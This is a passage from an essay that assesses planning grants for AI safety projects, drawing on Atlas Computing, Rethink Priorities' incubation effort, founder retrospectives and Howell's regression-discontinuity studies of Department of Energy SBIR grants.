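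In March 2025, Miyazono reported a new ten-month grant for tools that turn plain-language descriptions of cryptography into formal specifications. Atlas hired the researcher Jason Gross for the length of the grant. It was also moving its work on secure hardware into a separate company. By April, Gross had left early to pursue other projects, and Miyazono saw interest in large, well-funded efforts on hardware for governing AI and on formal verification (proving mathematically that software meets its specification).

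The plan had changed by August. Atlas Computing announced that it would list neglected problems and make it easier for small groups of specialists to start solving them. Miyazono had also become a research fellow at Convergent Research, a nonprofit that supports focused research organizations. Miyazono thought the hardware and verification work made more sense at the scale of those organizations, and much of it moved to Convergent Research.

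If the $100,000 paid for some of this thinking, it may have helped produce a valuable finding, that Atlas was the wrong organization for two of its main projects. But Miyazono never mentions the grant in these newsletters, and credits a new chief of staff, Tzu Kit Chan, with helping to form the strategy. Miyazono also doesn't discuss what Atlas should have done differently. Hiring for the new plan went slowly. Miyazono hoped in November that a few people would start in December or January, and in February that they would start later that quarter.

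An EA Forum post, *What's wrong with grantmaking*, makes the general case for what Atlas is now attempting. Applicants currently have to find a gap in the field, design a project to fill it, and show that they are the right people to run it. The post proposes that specialists do the first two jobs. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, already buys some of this work piecemeal. It pays $10,000 for a proposal it publishes and $1,000 for an idea, and the writer doesn't have to run the project. Under this model, a planner who never founds anything can still succeed if somebody else takes up the plan. Finding that person may be hard. One commenter on the post had spent five to eight years pitching ideas, hoping others would act on them.

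### A team that looked for founders

Snodin's *Incubating AI x-risk projects* describes a larger effort of this kind. From April to December 2023, a team at the research nonprofit Rethink Priorities looked for new projects that could reduce existential risk from AI. The team collected ideas, wrote memos on the best ones and searched for people to run them. This is the same sort of work that planning grants support, though the effort was not an Open Philanthropy planning grant.

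The team listed about 300 ideas, seriously considered 19, and looked for founders for four. One founding team was due to start in January 2024 on a project to prepare university students for careers in US policy, with roughly $65,000 in initial funding. Rethink Priorities also ran an AI advocacy project itself. The search took about 2.5 person-years. Snodin estimated, very roughly, that five people working full-time could launch two projects a year.

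The team then moved away from incubation. Funders were slower and harder to convince than Snodin had expected, and there were fewer strong founders. AI projects were difficult to hand to experienced entrepreneurs from other fields because founders needed to know AI safety well and have contacts in it. Some ideas needed only an existing team willing to take them on, rather than a new organization.

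Snodin's team scored ideas against a weighted list of criteria. Snodin later thought it would have been better to learn what the central people in AI safety believed, or to get to know one area first. At least once, the team did a fairly thorough check, concluded that there was a significant gap, and later found that other groups were already working there. A founder with a planning grant could easily make the same mistake, and the funder might then pay for a duplicate project.

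Snodin held these views with low confidence and expected funding to improve within a year or two. Funding has since improved a great deal. The shortage of founders seems to have lasted longer, as Coefficient Giving still called talent the bottleneck in 2026.

Julia Karbing, who directed the AI Safety Hub, does not seem to have published a comparable account. The nearest thing to a result comes from LASR Labs, the successor to the Hub's student program, which reports that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. But LASR Labs looks for people who want such jobs within a year, and the figure cannot show whether the Hub spent its early development money well.

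### The risk to the founder

Karbing and Miyazono both had some protection if their plans failed. Miyazono ran an organization that had other funders, and Karbing had personal funding from Open Philanthropy's Century Fellowship. Someone who quits a job for a few months of planning money has much less protection.

Before Open Philanthropy was renamed, one of its critics warned forum readers not to leave a job because it had promised them one year of funding. The critic thought that career changes usually take longer than a year, and that a second year of funding might depend on whether the person's work suited the funder's politics and reputation. The critic also advised readers to largely discount informal assurances about future grants, and to negotiate for two or three years of funding or find another funder to cover the gap.

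An Open Philanthropy staff member replied that its career grants were one-off by default and that most recipients seemed to know this. Most grants lasted less than a year, and the staff member guessed that most recipients found paid work within that time. The critic answered that few organizations had money to hire people for good work, though this might change within a year or two.

Neither of them offered data on what happened to recipients. The critic also had a grievance against Open Philanthropy, which they said would now fund almost none of the organizations they had been excited about. Still, the advice to plan for a refusal holds whatever the funder's motives, because some planning grants are supposed to end in refusal.

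Other founders' experience supports the advice. *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub* describes an outreach project that closed after six months, when its money from the FTX Future Fund ran out. The fund had collapsed along with its parent, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, so it could not have renewed the grant even if the results had been excellent. *Arkose is closing* describes an organization that held calls with 311 professionals between December 2023 and June 2025. In its last year it applied to all the major funders of such work, got little or no feedback, and decided to shut down.

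Another founder wound down a start-up for automating safety research in 2026. An investor had put in $125,000, and talks with Coefficient Giving began in December 2025. The founder asked for $1 million, and the funder declined in April, citing too little research experience. The founder came to think that small grants can do more harm than good when they keep a project going without paying for the work it needs. This objection applies more to small project grants than to planning grants, which only have to cover the planning. The founder's other regrets suggest that some early planning would have helped. More than a year into the work, a friend tried the product and could not understand the interface, and the founder wished they had produced clear test results six to ten months sooner.

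The shortest period of pre-seed funding Coefficient Giving offers is nine months. The funder's earlier calls could take up to 170 days, and at that speed a founder with nine months of money would have to apply for more in about the fourth month to be fairly sure of avoiding a gap in pay. Project Tailwind allows this, but only an idea that is already going well is likely to get seed funding so early. A founder whose idea is failing by then has about five months of pay left to find a job.

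### Who writes these accounts

Founders tend to write about a project when it launches or closes. They use launch posts to attract staff and donors, and closing posts to explain to supporters how the money was spent. Someone who spends four months on a plan and then takes another job has little to announce, although their experience would be the most useful for judging planning grants.

Suppose 20 founders receive planning money, and 8 launch something while 12 drop the idea. If 6 of those who launched write about the experience but only 2 of the others do, 75% of the published accounts will describe a success, although the true success rate is 40%.

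Anyone who may need more money also has reason to speak well of funders, especially in a field where one funder is much larger than the rest. Miyazono was writing to supporters while raising money, which may be why the August newsletter said that Atlas was "better than ever". Founders who have given up can be franker, but they may blame the funder too readily.

An organization's own surveys can also be skewed by who replies. Arkose reports that 78% of the professionals it spoke to said the first call sped up their involvement in AI safety. But only 52% of participants gave feedback straight after that call, and people who found it useless were probably less likely to reply.

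### Small-business grants at the Department of Energy

A better test would follow rejected applicants as well as funded ones. The economist Sabrina Howell did this in *Financing Innovation* (2017), which studied the US Department of Energy's Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) grants. Phase 1 pays a firm about $150,000 for early proof-of-concept work. Winners can then apply for Phase 2, which pays about $1 million.

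Officials rank the applicants in each competition, and the firms above a cutoff get the money. Firms just above the cutoff should be much like those just below it, except that they received a grant. Howell therefore treated any jump in later results at the cutoff as the effect of the grant, a method called regression discontinuity design.

The table combines the 2017 results with those in Howell (2014); in *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, an earlier version of the study; and in *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's summary of the research for the National Bureau of Economic Research.

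| Outcome | Effect of Phase 1 | Effect of Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of later venture capital | Rose from 10% to 19% | None measurable |
| Patents, weighted by citations | Large increase | Small increase |
| Revenue | Large increase | None measurable |
| Survival of the firm | Large increase | None measurable |

Almost 40% of Phase 1 winners never applied for Phase 2, and these were disproportionately firms that had already raised venture capital. The Phase 2 applicants were therefore a weaker group, and the result mainly shows that $1 million did little for firms that still needed government money, not that large later grants don't work in general.

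Howell concluded that the Phase 1 grants helped firms by paying for prototypes. Howell also concluded that the effect probably did not come from certification, which is economists' term for investors taking an award as a sign that experts think the firm is good. Firms that were short of money gained more, as one would expect if the cash mattered. The Phase 2 result is also evidence against certification, because a second award should be a further endorsement, yet it did not attract investors.

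Researchers who used the same method on a European Union program for small firms could test certification more directly, because some firms received a quality label but no money. Those firms did no better afterwards. The firms that received grants invested more, grew faster and failed less often.

### What carries over to nonprofits

These studies make it more plausible that a modest sum at the right time can change a project's outcome. They are better evidence for pre-seed grants that pay for a first piece of research than for grants that pay someone to look for an idea. A Phase 1 applicant already has a technology to test, whereas three of Open Philanthropy's recipients were asked to explore what they might do about a broad problem.

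Howell's main outcome, whether a company later raised venture capital, is also hard to copy. Venture capitalists decide separately from the Department of Energy and lose their own investors' money if they are wrong. In AI safety, the follow-on grant usually comes from the funder that paid for the planning. Its staff may give a larger grant because months with the founder have helped them judge the project, or because they have become attached to it, and the records would not show which. Money from an unconnected funder would be better evidence that the project is good. Certification could also matter more in AI safety if smaller funders copy the largest one's choices.

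Nonprofits have no sales, and many government grants also produce results that sales do not capture. Cohen et al. (2026) compare SBIR programs across US agencies, using measures that fit each agency's purpose. For the Department of Defense, they look at later research contracts and whether larger military suppliers use the technology. Firms with these grants attract more than $4 of other defense funding for each SBIR dollar, although that figure does not show what they would have attracted without the grant. For the National Institutes of Health, the measures include clinical trials and regulatory clearance. About a third of firms reach a clinical trial, regulatory clearance or a trademark.

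An AI safety funder could similarly record whether an AI company adopts a new group's tool, or whether a government uses its policy work. Some business measures would need little change. Howell (2019), a report for the Department of Energy, used US Census Bureau data to study firm growth, and a nonprofit's staff are just as easy to count. But staff size is a poor measure of success if the organization is working on the wrong problem, and a planning grant that stops a bad project would score zero on nearly all these measures. To count such a grant as a success, the funder would have to record why each founder stopped and check later whether the decision still looked right.

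The small number of grants also makes their effect hard to measure. If planning money raised a founder's chance of outside funding from 10% to 19%, as Phase 1 did for venture capital, a simple randomized comparison would need about 240 founders with grants and 240 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Open Philanthropy has published six planning awards in AI safety and governance.
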